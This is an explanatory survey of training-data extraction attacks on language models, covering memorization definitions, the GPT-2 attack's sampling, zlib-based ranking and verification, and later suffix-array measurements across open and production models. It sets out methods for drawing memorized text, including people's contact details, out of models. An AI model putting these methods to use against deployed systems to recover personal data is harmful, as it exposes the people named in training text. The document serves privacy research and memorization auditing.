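# Training-data extraction attacks on production language models

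## How language models come to repeat their training text

Training-data extraction means getting a language model to output passages of the text it learned from. A language model is a program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text, using patterns drawn from an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. Most of what it produces is new, but some is copied. Researchers extracted training text from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2021, from ChatGPT in 2023 and from several commercial chatbots in 2025 and 2026. The extracted text included people's contact details. During those years, developers assured the public that their models store no copies of their training text, or seldom repeat it.

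The copies raise a privacy problem because web documents contain names, birthdays and email addresses, and European law gives people a right to have such data erased. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Hubble* that courts could consider how much a model memorizes when deciding whether training on protected works was fair. A password, card number or other secret can do harm even if it leaks only once. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that an attacker can check a candidate number by other means.

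### Tokens, training and decoding

A model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 tokens in the first of Meta's Llama models). Given the text so far, it computes a score y(v) for every token v in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(v | text so far) = exp(y(v)/T) / Σ exp(y(u)/T)

The sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Setting the temperature T to 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, higher values flatten it, and values near 0 put almost all the probability on the top token. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

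Training sets a model's weights (or parameters), the numbers that determine how likely it considers each possible next token. At each step, the training procedure computes the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a stretch of real text, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise them. This is repeated over billions or trillions of tokens. Learning that a plural subject takes a plural verb raises these probabilities, and so does learning that a particular phone number follows a particular name. The grammatical rule helps on millions of passages, while the phone number helps only where it appears. This helps explain why most text leaves no recoverable copy, while text that recurs word for word often does.

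To produce text, the software picks one token, appends it and repeats the calculation. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, so the same prompt (the text a user supplies) always yields the same continuation. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and top-k sampling limits the draw to the k most probable tokens. Many production models sample, so their answers can vary between attempts.

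Greedy decoding can fail to reproduce a passage that the model has memorized. Hayes and colleagues gave Pythia 12B, a 12-billion-parameter model from a family built partly to study memorization, the first 50 tokens of a training passage and compared its output with the next 50. Greedy decoding, which always picks the top-ranked token, reproduced 36 tokens until it reached a point where the true token ranked second, and it never returned to the passage. Under top-k sampling with k = 40, the model had a 16.2 percent chance of producing all 50 tokens. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For this passage, that is about 65 percent after six attempts and 95 percent after seventeen.

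A 16 percent chance of producing a given 50-token passage is very high. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that even a one-in-a-thousand chance requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token.

### From base model to product

This first and longest stage of training produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers then train it further on instructions paired with good replies. They commonly also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which shifts the weights toward replies that human raters prefer. The result is an aligned model, which acts as a chat assistant and refuses some requests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) note in *Scalable Extraction of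 Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that OpenAI's GPT-4 learned at this stage to refuse certain requests related to extracting training data.

A production model is a model that a company offers to the public as a product, together with its interface, query limits, and sometimes filters that block prompts or outputs. Alignment changes the model's weights, but it starts from weights that already encode the training text, and filters do not change them. The model can therefore contain copied text even if the product never displays it.

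### Memorization and extraction

A model has memorized a text when its weights encode that specific text. Researchers detect this by checking whether the model has an unusually high probability of producing the text, compared with similar text it cannot have seen. Extraction means getting the model to output text it has memorized. It is narrower than memorization because a model can encode a passage that no known prompt will make it output.

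Hayes and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, define memorization differently. They write that models do not contain bitwise copies of their training data, and that a model has memorized an example if suitable prompts can induce a very close copy of it. The two accounts agree about passages that a model reproduces but disagree about passages that it never reproduces. They therefore also disagree about how much can be concluded when a model's outputs contain no copied training text.

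Nasr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memorization by what the person prompting the model has access to. Here 𝕏 is the training set, Gen(p) is the model's output on prompt p, and [p ‖ x] is the string p followed directly by x.

- **Discoverable memorization:** [p ‖ x] is in 𝕏, and Gen(p) = x. The tester prompts with the true beginning of the passage and gets the true continuation.
- **Extractable memorization:** x is in 𝕏, and someone without access to 𝕏 can construct some prompt p for which Gen(p) = x.

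Suppose one page in a training set contains the line "Spare keys for the boathouse are with Ines Okafor, 555-0142." If an auditor who has the training set enters the first seven words and the model completes the line with the name and number, the line is discoverable. It is also extractable if a stranger who has never seen the page can get the model to produce it, for example by entering "Boathouse contact:" or by entering a few unrelated words and letting the model generate a long text. If only those exact seven words produce the line, the stranger will probably never find it. A line can also be extractable without being discoverable. Many pages may begin with similar words, so that the auditor's prompt produces a different keyholder's name, while the stranger's long output happens to include the line.

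Measurements on real models show both kinds of mismatch. Nasr and colleagues tested a set of passages from the training data of GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They found 30.1 percent discoverable and 14.5 percent extractable after generating several hundred billion tokens. Only 35 percent of the discoverable passages were also extractable, and some extracted passages had failed the discoverable test. Researchers often treat the discoverable rate as an upper bound on what an attack could recover and the amount actual attacks recover as a lower bound. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) calls both bounds loose, and the passages that only an attack found confirm this for the upper bound. The discoverable test also requires the training set, which companies keep secret, so outsiders can usually try only the attack on a commercial model.

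The extractable definition sets no limit on the number of attempts, and with enough of them a sampling model will eventually output almost anything. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore call a passage extractably memorized only if its probability exceeds what comparable unseen text reaches and a fixed procedure is almost certain to reproduce it within a realistic number of queries. The second condition excludes much of what a model has memorized. They found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with openly available weights, had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts.

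### What makes memorization more likely

Most later work builds on measurements by Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They ran the discoverable test, which they call "extractable", on the four GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were all trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte dataset. They drew roughly 500,000 passages of 50 to 500 tokens from it, deliberately including many that occur hundreds of times. For each passage, they withheld the last 50 tokens (about 25 words), prompted the model with the rest, decoded greedily and counted only exact matches.

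The share of passages that models reproduced rose log-linearly with model size, the number of times a passage occurred in the training set, and prompt length, so multiplying any one of these by a fixed factor added a fixed amount to the share. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points, so a doubling added a little under 6. The share rose with repetition from 2 copies to about 900. Models did reproduce text that occurred only a few times, but rarely. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33 percent of the passages when prompted with 50 tokens of context and 65 percent with 450.

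Better guessing is not the main reason larger models reproduce more of their training text. Carlini and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the passages correctly, against 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. GPT-2's correct completions were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases, and larger GPT-2 models did barely better than smaller ones.

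The percentages do not represent the whole training set, because the sample was full of repeated text. On random 1,000-token passages, the largest model reproduced the last 50 tokens 7 percent of the time and the smallest did so 4 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the largest GPT-2. From this the researchers estimated that at least 1 percent of the Pile can be recovered from the largest model. The link between model size and memorization holds only within a model family. OPT, a family of models that Meta trained on partly different, deduplicated data, showed the same upward trend at a far lower level. Its 66-billion-parameter model reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. The researchers could not tell whether careful curation or the different data was responsible.

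Later work has kept all three factors and qualified each of them. The effect of repetition depends on how often a text occurs relative to the rest of the training data. Wei and colleagues trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions a randomly chosen number of times between 0 and 256. The 2022 study had no such random assignment, and text that repeats naturally may also be easier text. The same number of copies produced weaker memorization in the larger collection. Text that appeared only in the first quarter of training had left no measurable memorization by the end, while text confined to the last quarter was easier to recover than text spread throughout. The results also depended on how memorization was measured. For news-like passages from Wikipedia, the model's probabilities showed memorization at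 4 copies, but exact reproduction began to appear only at 16.

Larger models memorize text from fewer copies. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, mixed excerpts from public-domain books into 83 billion tokens of training text and prompted models with the first 50 tokens of each excerpt. No model reproduced more than 50 tokens of any excerpt that occurred fewer than 8 times. At 16 occurrences, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced two excerpts for 5,000 tokens, and the 1-billion-parameter model reproduced one for 50. At 128 occurrences, the largest model reproduced 248 of 500 excerpts for 8,000 tokens, while the 3-billion-parameter model reproduced only three. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that capacity grows mainly with parameter count even for random strings of zeros and ones. Models can't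 guess such strings from general knowledge, so the result separates memorizing from guessing, but the strings are far from ordinary language.

The older greedy, word-for-word test undercounts memorized text, especially in large models. Hayes and colleagues drew 10,000 emails from the Pile and found greedy rates of 1.3 percent for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and 3.07 percent for the 12-billion-parameter one. Allowing unlimited sampling attempts raised these to 9.04 and 16.07 percent, a worst case that would take any real attacker an impractical number of attempts. The greedy test also misses copies with small deviations, such as a different space around a dash. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data are public, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that 0.61 percent of sampled Wikipedia passages passed the greedy verbatim test. The rate rose to 2.57 percent when they counted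 near-verbatim versions (up to five token edits) that the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing. Under this looser test, the rate stayed near zero for Wikipedia text from after the model's training cutoff.

The understanding of how prompt length affects recall has changed most. Xu and colleagues found that the effect depends on where in the training text the prompt begins. When the prompt started at the first token of a training sequence, short prompts triggered the most recall, and longer ones reduced it in the smaller models. When the prompt started even slightly later, recall dropped sharply. Longer prompts then increased recall, as the 2022 work would suggest, but never to the level of prompts from the very start. Tests that always begin at the opening of a document therefore measure the most favourable case for recall, whereas a user's words may match a passage from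 the middle.

The prompt's content matters as well as its length, especially clearly for personal details. In the biographies that Wei and colleagues inserted, an attacker who already had most of a person's entry could recover the missing detail from the 8-billion-parameter model with close to 100 percent accuracy after only 16 copies. Accuracy fell steeply when the attacker had only the person's name.

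## The GPT-2 attack: generating text, ranking it and checking it

Planting biographies in a training set shows what a model retains of text the experimenters chose. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) had earlier used the same approach, inserting random "canary" strings into training data and comparing how well the model predicted them with how well it predicted similar strings left out of training. An outsider has a harder task, because they don't know what the training set contains or which parts the model has memorized. Before 2020, extraction without planted text had worked only on small models trained under artificial conditions, or when the attacker already knew what kind of secret to look for.

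Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attacked GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), which appeared in peer-reviewed form at the USENIX Security conference in August 2021. Their main target was the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked on Reddit. GPT-2 suited the researchers because any text they extracted had already been public. OpenAI had also released the model but not the dataset, so they could not tune the attack to the training data, even by accident. They assumed an attacker who can enter text and read the probabilities the model assigns, but cannot inspect its weights. They looked for anything the model had memorized, rather than text about a particular person or from a particular document.

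### Generating samples

The researchers generated three sets of 200,000 samples, with each sample 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) long. For the first set, they gave the model only the start-of-text marker and used top-k sampling with k = 40. The samples varied little because the model kept following its likeliest openings, which led to the same texts. Several hundred samples were copies of the user guidelines of Vaughn Live, a streaming site.

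For the second collection, they started at a temperature of 10 and lowered it to 1 over the first 20 tokens. If one token's score exceeds another's by 5, the first is about 148 times as probable at temperature 1 but only 1.6 times as probable at temperature 10. The high starting temperature therefore made the openings vary widely, but it had to come down because the model would otherwise soon depart from any memorized passage it had begun.

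For the third method of generating text, the researchers prompted GPT-2 with the first 5 to 10 tokens of lines from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and then used top-k sampling. OpenAI had collected GPT-2's training pages through Reddit links, so the researchers avoided that method to reduce the chance of prompting the model with text it was trained on.

### Ranking them

Most of the 600,000 samples were ordinary new text, so the researchers needed a score that would bring the copied ones to the top. Membership inference, judging from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data, usually starts from the observation that models assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Perplexity expresses this as a single number for a text of n tokens:

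PP = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

The sum runs over the tokens x₁ to xₙ. Perplexity is 1 if the model gives every token a probability of 1, and 20 if it gives every token a probability of 1/20. Low perplexity means the model predicted the text well.

Ranking samples by perplexity alone worked poorly. In many of the lowest-perplexity samples, GPT-2 had repeated one phrase over and over, text that need not have appeared on any web page. Others were copied but uninteresting, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or the MIT software licence, which occurs thousands of times online. The researchers therefore looked for samples whose perplexity under GPT-2 was much lower than a second measure of predictability would suggest.

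One such measure is zlib, a general-purpose compression program. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) explains how it works: zlib builds a dictionary of the substrings that recur within a text and encodes them in bits. It has no training data, so its output size reflects only the repetition in the text itself. If Z is the size in bits of the compressed sample, the score is

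S = ln PP / Z

and, as *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) notes, smaller values point to training text.

The invented numbers below show how the score works. The third column converts perplexity (PP) into bits so that it can be compared with the size of zlib's output. An ideal code built from a model's probabilities would need n × log₂ PP bits for a text of n tokens.

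| Invented 256-token sample | Perplexity | Bits using GPT-2's probabilities | Bits using zlib | S × 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence repeated throughout | 1.1 | 35 | 300 | 31.8 |
| A newly composed news report | 12 | 918 | 5,000 | 49.7 |
| An office directory with names and phone numbers | 1.3 | 97 | 4,500 | 5.8 |

Ranking by perplexity puts the repeated sentence first, while the compression score puts the directory first by a wide margin. The repeated sentence is also easy for zlib to compress, so repetition is enough to explain its low perplexity. The directory contains little repetition, and knowing English doesn't help a model predict which number belongs to which name. GPT-2 would still need only 97 bits for the directory, compared with 4,500 for zlib, most likely because the training data contained a copy of it. A high compression score is only a reason to suspect memorization,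 however. GPT-2 also needs far fewer bits than zlib for the news report in the example, because it has learned how English news reports are usually written.

Perplexity is an average per token and Z is a total, but this made no difference because all the samples had the same length. On texts of different lengths, this version of the score favours longer ones. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which tests membership inference on OLMo 2, uses the summed log-probability instead of the average.

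The researchers used four measures besides perplexity and zlib. Two compared the largest GPT-2 with the Small and Medium versions, which OpenAI trained on the same data but which can memorize less of it. One compared the sample's perplexity with that of the same text in lower case, since the low perplexity of a copied headline or error log depends on its exact capitals. The last took the lowest perplexity over any 50 consecutive tokens, to catch a copied passage surrounded by new text.

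Pairing each of the three collections with each of the six scores gave 18 configurations. For each one, the researchers selected 100 of the 1,000 top-ranked samples, favoring higher ranks so that half came from the top 250. They dropped near-duplicates, meaning samples that shared at least half of their three-word sequences with another.

### Checking the candidates

One of four authors searched Google for the text of each of the 1,800 candidates and counted a sample as memorized if a substantial part of it matched a web page exactly. A match showed that the text existed online but did not prove that GPT-2 had trained on it, so the researchers sent all 1,800 samples to GPT-2's creators at OpenAI, who searched the training set for the same three-token sequences occurring close together. This search could confirm samples that the authors had marked as memorized, but it could not find memorized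 samples that they had missed.

OpenAI's part in the study went beyond this search. Two of the twelve authors, Tom Brown and Ariel Herbert-Voss, worked at OpenAI, and Herbert-Voss was also at Harvard. According to the paper's statement of contributions, both helped propose the research question, and Herbert-Voss was one of three people who wrote the code for generating and verifying candidates. The other authors came from Google, Apple and three universities. Outsiders could have generated and ranked the samples without OpenAI's help, because both steps required only the public model. Confirming the samples against the real training data, and counting how often a string occurred there, required OpenAI's cooperation. The study is therefore good evidence that an outsider's attack works, but it was not a fully external audit.

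### What the attack recovered

The researchers confirmed that 604 of the 1,800 candidates, about a third, were distinct memorized samples. The table gives the number confirmed out of 100 for each configuration.

| Score | From an empty prompt | With decaying temperature | From web-page prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Against GPT-2 Small | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Against GPT-2 Medium | 38 | 33 | 45 |
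| Against zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Best 50-token window | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Against lower-case text | 53 | 22 | 60 |

The best configuration, web-page prompts with the zlib score, had a hit rate of 67 percent. On text from an empty prompt, replacing perplexity with the zlib score raised the hit rate from 9 to 59 percent. The cells add up to more than 604 because different scores often selected the same sample.

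The zlib score was worse at finding rare text. It mostly turned up news headlines, licences and forum strings, and only one random-looking sequence, whereas the comparisons with GPT-2 Small and Medium found 13 and 10. This is probably because zlib isn't trained on text, so a widely copied software licence can rank as high as a private phone number. The smaller GPT-2 models have memorized the licence too, so comparing against them keeps it from ranking highly.

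In a newer test, the zlib score did slightly worse than plain likelihood. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, gave GPT-Neo 1.3B the first 50 tokens of 1,000 training passages, generated 20 continuations of each, and used different scores to choose the likeliest copy. With their best generation method, plain likelihood chose correctly for 50.8 percent of the passages, the zlib score for 50.1 percent and the lower-case comparison for 43.7 percent. About half of the top-ranked continuations were therefore wrong, even though the passages had been selected to be fairly easy to extract. Al Sahili and colleagues were comparing continuations of the same known beginning, where the model's own probability already provides most of the information. The GPT-2 attack used the score to compare unrelated texts, some of them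 endless repetitions, so the correction for repetition made a large difference. *AttenMIA* (2026) recreates the GPT-2 attack's method of generating and ranking text as the baseline for a newer score.

News, mostly about American politics, was the largest group, with 109 of the 604 samples. Log files and error reports accounted for 79, licences and terms of use for 54, source code for 31 and religious texts for 25. Many passages continued well beyond 256 tokens. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021), a post by four of the study's authors, describes a configuration file for a computer game. GPT-2 was given the file's first two lines and produced the remaining 1,446 lines with more than 99 percent of the characters correct.

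Samples with names or contact information made up a smaller share, about 13 percent of the total according to Wallace and colleagues. The researchers found 46 samples that named individuals outside news stories and 32 with contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. In one case, a short prompt made GPT-2 output a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, all correct. The researchers got this person's permission before publishing a redacted version.

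Anyone could have found these details online, and Wallace and colleagues say that none of them was secret. The objection is that the person had posted the contact details for a software project, and a chatbot built on GPT-2 might give them to a stranger who had asked about something else. The model also combined real people's data into false statements. In one sample, it described a real murder from 2013 but named as the killer a man who had died in the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting. The model also preserved some text that site owners had since removed from the original web pages.

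### Text from a single document

To describe how rare a memorized string is, the researchers called it *k-eidetic* if the model can produce it and it occurs in at most k training documents, where a document is a whole web page. The strings with k = 1 included the usernames of six people in one online chat and nine random-looking sequences of 10 to 87 characters.

Each of the nine sequences appeared in only one document, but between 10 and 311 times within it. Carlini (2020), in *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*, writes that most of the personal data found in only one document was also repeated inside it. OpenAI had removed duplicate documents, but not repetition within a document. GPT-2 also went through its dataset about 12 times during training, so it was trained on even the sequence with 10 occurrences roughly 120 times.

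The researchers used a page on Pastebin, a site for sharing plain text, to look for a threshold in how many times text must occur before GPT-2 reproduces it. The page listed Reddit links, some many times over. They prompted three sizes of GPT-2 with the links' shared beginning and generated 10,000 continuations from each. The largest model reproduced every link in their list that occurred 33 times or more, and none of the three that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest model reproduced none, although one link occurred 359 times. These links occurred naturally, but the list is short and comes from one unusual page, so 33 is not a general limit below which text is safe.

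### Memorization without overfitting

The results contradicted the widely held view that models leak training data because they overfit. A model's loss on a text is the average of −ln P over the text's tokens, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. A model overfits when its loss is much lower on training text than on similar text held back for testing. Earlier research had shown that overfitting is enough to make a model leak information about its training data, and many attacks relied on it. Developers train large language models on enormous deduplicated datasets, often in a single pass, which leaves little gap between the two losses, so many people concluded that these models would memorize almost nothing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the US patent office that copying from any one work would be trivial at most, and OpenAI made a similar argument.

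A small gap between training and test loss does not rule out leakage, because overfitting is sufficient for leakage but not necessary. The gap is also an average over the whole dataset, so it can be small even if the model has memorized some of the data. Suppose a model's loss is 3 per token, and it then memorizes one training token in every 10,000 so well that its loss on those tokens falls to zero. Its average training loss falls by only 0.0003, but in a dataset of 10 billion tokens, that would be a million memorized tokens.

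GPT-2's training loss was only about 10 percent below its test loss, and the gap was roughly the same in every size of the model. Yet the largest version reproduced links that the smallest did not, so the gap could not have predicted which model would leak more. Wallace and colleagues still argue that memorization must be rare, since the two losses are nearly identical. A small gap limits how much text a model can have memorized perfectly, but that text can still include someone's phone number.

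One objection is that GPT-2 was trained on its data for 12 passes, and a model trained on each page only once has less opportunity to memorize it. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) followed models of different sizes through training and found that larger ones memorize a bigger share of their data before overfitting begins and forget less as training continues. Measurements of GPT-Neo models in 2022 also showed more memorization in larger models.

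### Why 604 was a loose lower bound

The researchers inspected 0.3 percent of the 600,000 samples they generated. The 604 they confirmed make up 0.1 percent of all the samples, which they call an "extremely loose lower bound" because each further candidate would have needed a manual check.

The attack's prompts also missed much of what GPT-2 had memorized. Under greedy decoding, the model continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of π, but it continued "pi is 3.14159" with 799. Likewise, none of the 273 extracted passages that came from web-page prompts reappeared reliably when the researchers entered the same short prompt again, but nearly all did when they entered all the text that had preceded the memorized part.

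Nasr and colleagues later repeated the attack with short prompts from Wikipedia and replaced the manual searches with automatic matching against web-scale text. They generated one billion tokens from GPT-2, compared with about 154 million in the original study. Of the billion tokens, 0.135 percent belonged to 50-token strings copied word for word, and 165,628 of these strings were distinct. This count isn't directly comparable with the original study's 604 samples, because 50-token strings overlap and a copied 256-token sample contains 207 of them. But even if all 604 samples had been copied in full, they would have contained only about 125,000 such strings.

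## Showing that an output was copied from the training data

Nasr and colleagues calculate that the original GPT-2 attack, which relied on manual checking, verifiably recovered only about 0.00001 percent of the training data. Other researchers prompted models with real training passages and found that many models memorize roughly 1 percent of their training data. The difference may arise because attackers without the training data wrote prompts that drew out far less memorized text, or because their attacks drew out plenty of it and nobody could check the output fast enough to notice.

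To separate these possibilities, Nasr and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 attack on nine open models whose developers had published both the weights and the training data. They downloaded 100 million bytes of Wikipedia, picked hundreds of millions of random five-token blocks from it, and had the models continue from each block. They used the published training data only afterwards, to check whether it contained the models' outputs. They found that slow checking explained most of the gap.

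### Searching the training data by computer

Reading through trillions of tokens for every string of output would take far too long. Nasr and colleagues instead built a suffix array, an index that lets a computer find a string without reading the text from the beginning. A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some position to the end. If each word counts as one token, the text "the key is under the mat" has six suffixes, and the suffix array puts them in alphabetical order:

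1. is under the mat
2. key is under the mat
3. mat
4. the key is under the mat
5. the mat
6. under the mat

Any string that occurs in the text is the beginning of at least one suffix. To look up "under the", the computer compares it with the middle entry in the sorted list of suffixes, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats this with the other half. Searching a list of 9 trillion entries takes about 43 steps.

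A short match with the training data is weak evidence of copying, since any fluent text contains phrases that someone has written before. Nasr and colleagues therefore counted output as memorized only where at least 50 consecutive tokens matched the training data exactly. To choose this length, they measured accidental overlap between RedPajama, a large public training dataset, and news articles written after it was created. Leaving out direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens and doubled that number to be safe. They also excluded strings such as repeated spaces and lists of numbers, which can match for more than 50 tokens without any memorization.

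### What the open models produced

Each model generated one billion tokens. The table gives the share of those tokens that were part of a copied 50-token string, and the number of different copied strings. It leaves out two versions of Pythia trained on deduplicated data, whose results were close to those of the ordinary versions.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Share of output copied | Distinct 50-token strings |
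|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 | 0.160% | 365,479 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 | 0.236% | 444,948 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| Pythia | 1.4 | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| Pythia | 6.9 | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| RedPajama-INCITE | 3 | 0.772% | 1,596,928 |
| RedPajama-INCITE | 7 | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |

The share of output that is copied is hard to interpret by itself, because a model that output the same software licence thousands of times would have a high share while revealing almost nothing. The count of distinct copied strings avoids this problem, and it rises with model size within each family. GPT-Neo 6B copied a slightly smaller share of its output than the 2.7-billion-parameter version but produced a third more distinct strings.

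These counts also depend on how much text the researchers generated. With a small amount of output, Pythia 1.4B appears to have memorized more than GPT-Neo 6B. As the output grows, Pythia increasingly repeats strings it has already produced, and GPT-Neo overtakes it. Nasr and colleagues wanted to estimate the total such a count would reach if they could generate text forever.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then later make a second catch. If they mark 100 fish, and 20 of the 100 fish in the second catch have marks, they estimate that the lake holds 100 × 100 / 20 = 500 fish. The method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. Applied to memorized strings, it gives a total that is far too low, because a model is much more likely to output some strings than others, so the same few keep recurring.

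The researchers got better results from the Good–Turing method, which uses the frequencies of the strings seen so far to predict the chance that the next one will be new. They simulated one draw after another, updating the frequencies each time. This method also underestimated the total when it had little data. From one billion tokens, it predicted about 3.6 million distinct strings for GPT-Neo 6B, but the researchers found more than 30 million when they generated 500 times as much text. The model could output nearly a gigabyte of its training data. Since its weights can be compressed to a few gigabytes without making the model less useful, Nasr and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of its capacity holds text copied word for word.

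Even so, the attack missed much of what GPT-Neo 6B was known to have memorized. It recovered 1,799 of the 5,010 passages that the discoverable test had found (the 35 percent overlap given earlier). It also recovered 618 passages that had failed the test. The researchers suspect that these passages failed because the test uses greedy decoding, which produces only one continuation of each prompt.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the discoverable test is a reasonably accurate guide to what an attacker can extract, though the low overlap only moderately supports this. They recommend the test to developers because it is much easier to run than a large-scale attack.

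### When the training data are secret

The developers of many models release the weights but not the training data. For these semi-open models, Nasr and colleagues used a substitute for the training set, a 9-terabyte auxiliary dataset assembled from four large public collections of training text. The researchers measured the sizes below after tokenizing the text and removing duplicate documents.

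- The Pile, 400 gigabytes, which includes Wikipedia, computer code and general web pages.
- RefinedWeb, 1,080 gigabytes, mostly web pages and part of the data behind the Falcon models.
- RedPajama, 2,240 gigabytes, which its makers intended as a reproduction of the training data for Meta's LLaMA.
- Dolma, 5,600 gigabytes, mostly web pages, with some code and scientific papers.

The suffix array for this dataset takes up 45 terabytes, five times as much as the text. No single computer could hold it in memory, so the researchers split it into 32 parts and loaded them one at a time. Building the index and running every search in the study took three weeks on one large rented machine.

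A match in the auxiliary dataset is indirect evidence that an output was copied from the training data. The output appears word for word in text collected from the web, and fifty tokens of varied text are very unlikely to match by coincidence, so the model was almost certainly trained on that text. The match doesn't identify the page the model learned it from or show that the developer used any of the dataset's four collections.

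| Model | Parameters (billions) | Share of output copied | Distinct 50-token strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 1.3 | 0.031% | 38,941 |
| OPT | 6.7 | 0.094% | 108,787 |
| Falcon | 7 | 0.069% | 101,585 |
| Falcon | 40 | 0.122% | 199,520 |
| Mistral | 7 | 0.515% | 1,322,674 |
| LLaMA | 7 | 0.294% | 627,719 |
| LLaMA | 65 | 0.789% | 2,934,762 |

Every model produced some copied text. Nasr and colleagues attribute part of the variation between models to the amount of training. Meta trained LLaMA on more text than is efficient for models of its size, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run, and it trained OPT on less. The highest share of copied output, at least 0.85 percent, came from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that OpenAI sold access to without publishing its weights, although the researchers could afford only a much smaller sample from it.

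The gap between Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B is harder to explain. The two models are about equally large and accurate, but Mistral produced 13 times as many distinct copied strings. Nasr and colleagues doubt that a closer match between the auxiliary dataset and Mistral's training data could account for a tenfold difference. That explanation is even less likely because the auxiliary dataset includes RefinedWeb, which is part of Falcon's training data.

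All these figures are lower bounds, because the auxiliary dataset does not contain everything the developers used. If a model outputs a passage from a book or website that is in none of the four collections, the search finds nothing and the researchers count the passage as new. They also count a copied passage as new if the model changed one word and left fewer than 50 matching tokens on either side. The undercount is limited because the passages that models memorize most readily occur many times online, so they are likely to appear at least once in 9 terabytes of web text.

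To measure how many matches the auxiliary dataset misses, Nasr and colleagues checked 494 pieces of ChatGPT output obtained with a different attack. The dataset contained 70 of them, while a manual Google search found 150. Some of the difference arises because the manual search accepted near-verbatim matches and the automatic search was stricter, but much of it is probably due to pages missing from the dataset.

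The dataset's contents mattered more than its size. Searching a random 200 gigabytes of it would have found just under 20 percent of the matches. The researchers extrapolated that doubling the full dataset would add another 20 percent, assuming the new text resembled the old. Dolma, the largest collection, contributed the most matches. RefinedWeb contributed the fewest, though it is more than twice the size of the Pile, and nearly all of RedPajama's matches also appeared in the other collections.

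### Two ways to misread a match

The 50-token rule is based on comparing human-written texts. New news articles rarely share more than 25 tokens with older text by accident. But language models learn to predict the most likely next words, so a model may produce existing wording by accident more often than a human writer does. Finding out how often requires measuring how well a model reproduces text it has never seen.

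Many researchers have skipped this step. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues criticize studies, from *Speak, Memory* (2023) to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), that count each much shorter match as evidence of memorization. A good model will continue "The novel was first published in the United" with "States" whether or not it has memorized the page.

Cooper and colleagues cite Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), *Language models may verbatim complete text they were not explicitly trained on*, and Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), *How much do language models memorize?*, as arguing that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization, since models can also complete real text that was not in their training data. If this were true in general, extracting a passage would not show that the model's weights encode it.

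Cooper and colleagues accept that a model can reproduce text for reasons other than memorization, and they begin with an extreme case. They asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 50-token passages word for word. It succeeded on 70.1 percent of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and on 70.6 percent of 3,000 Wikipedia passages written after its training ended. It was copying from the prompt, so its success with the training passages is not evidence that it had memorized them.

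A published test for memorization can count a sentence as memorized even when the model could not have seen it in training. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) counts a sentence as memorized if a program can find a prompt shorter than the sentence that makes the model output it. Cooper and colleagues applied a version of this test to Llama 2 13B and found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, years after the model's training ended. The prompt for Brunson's sentence reused several of its words.

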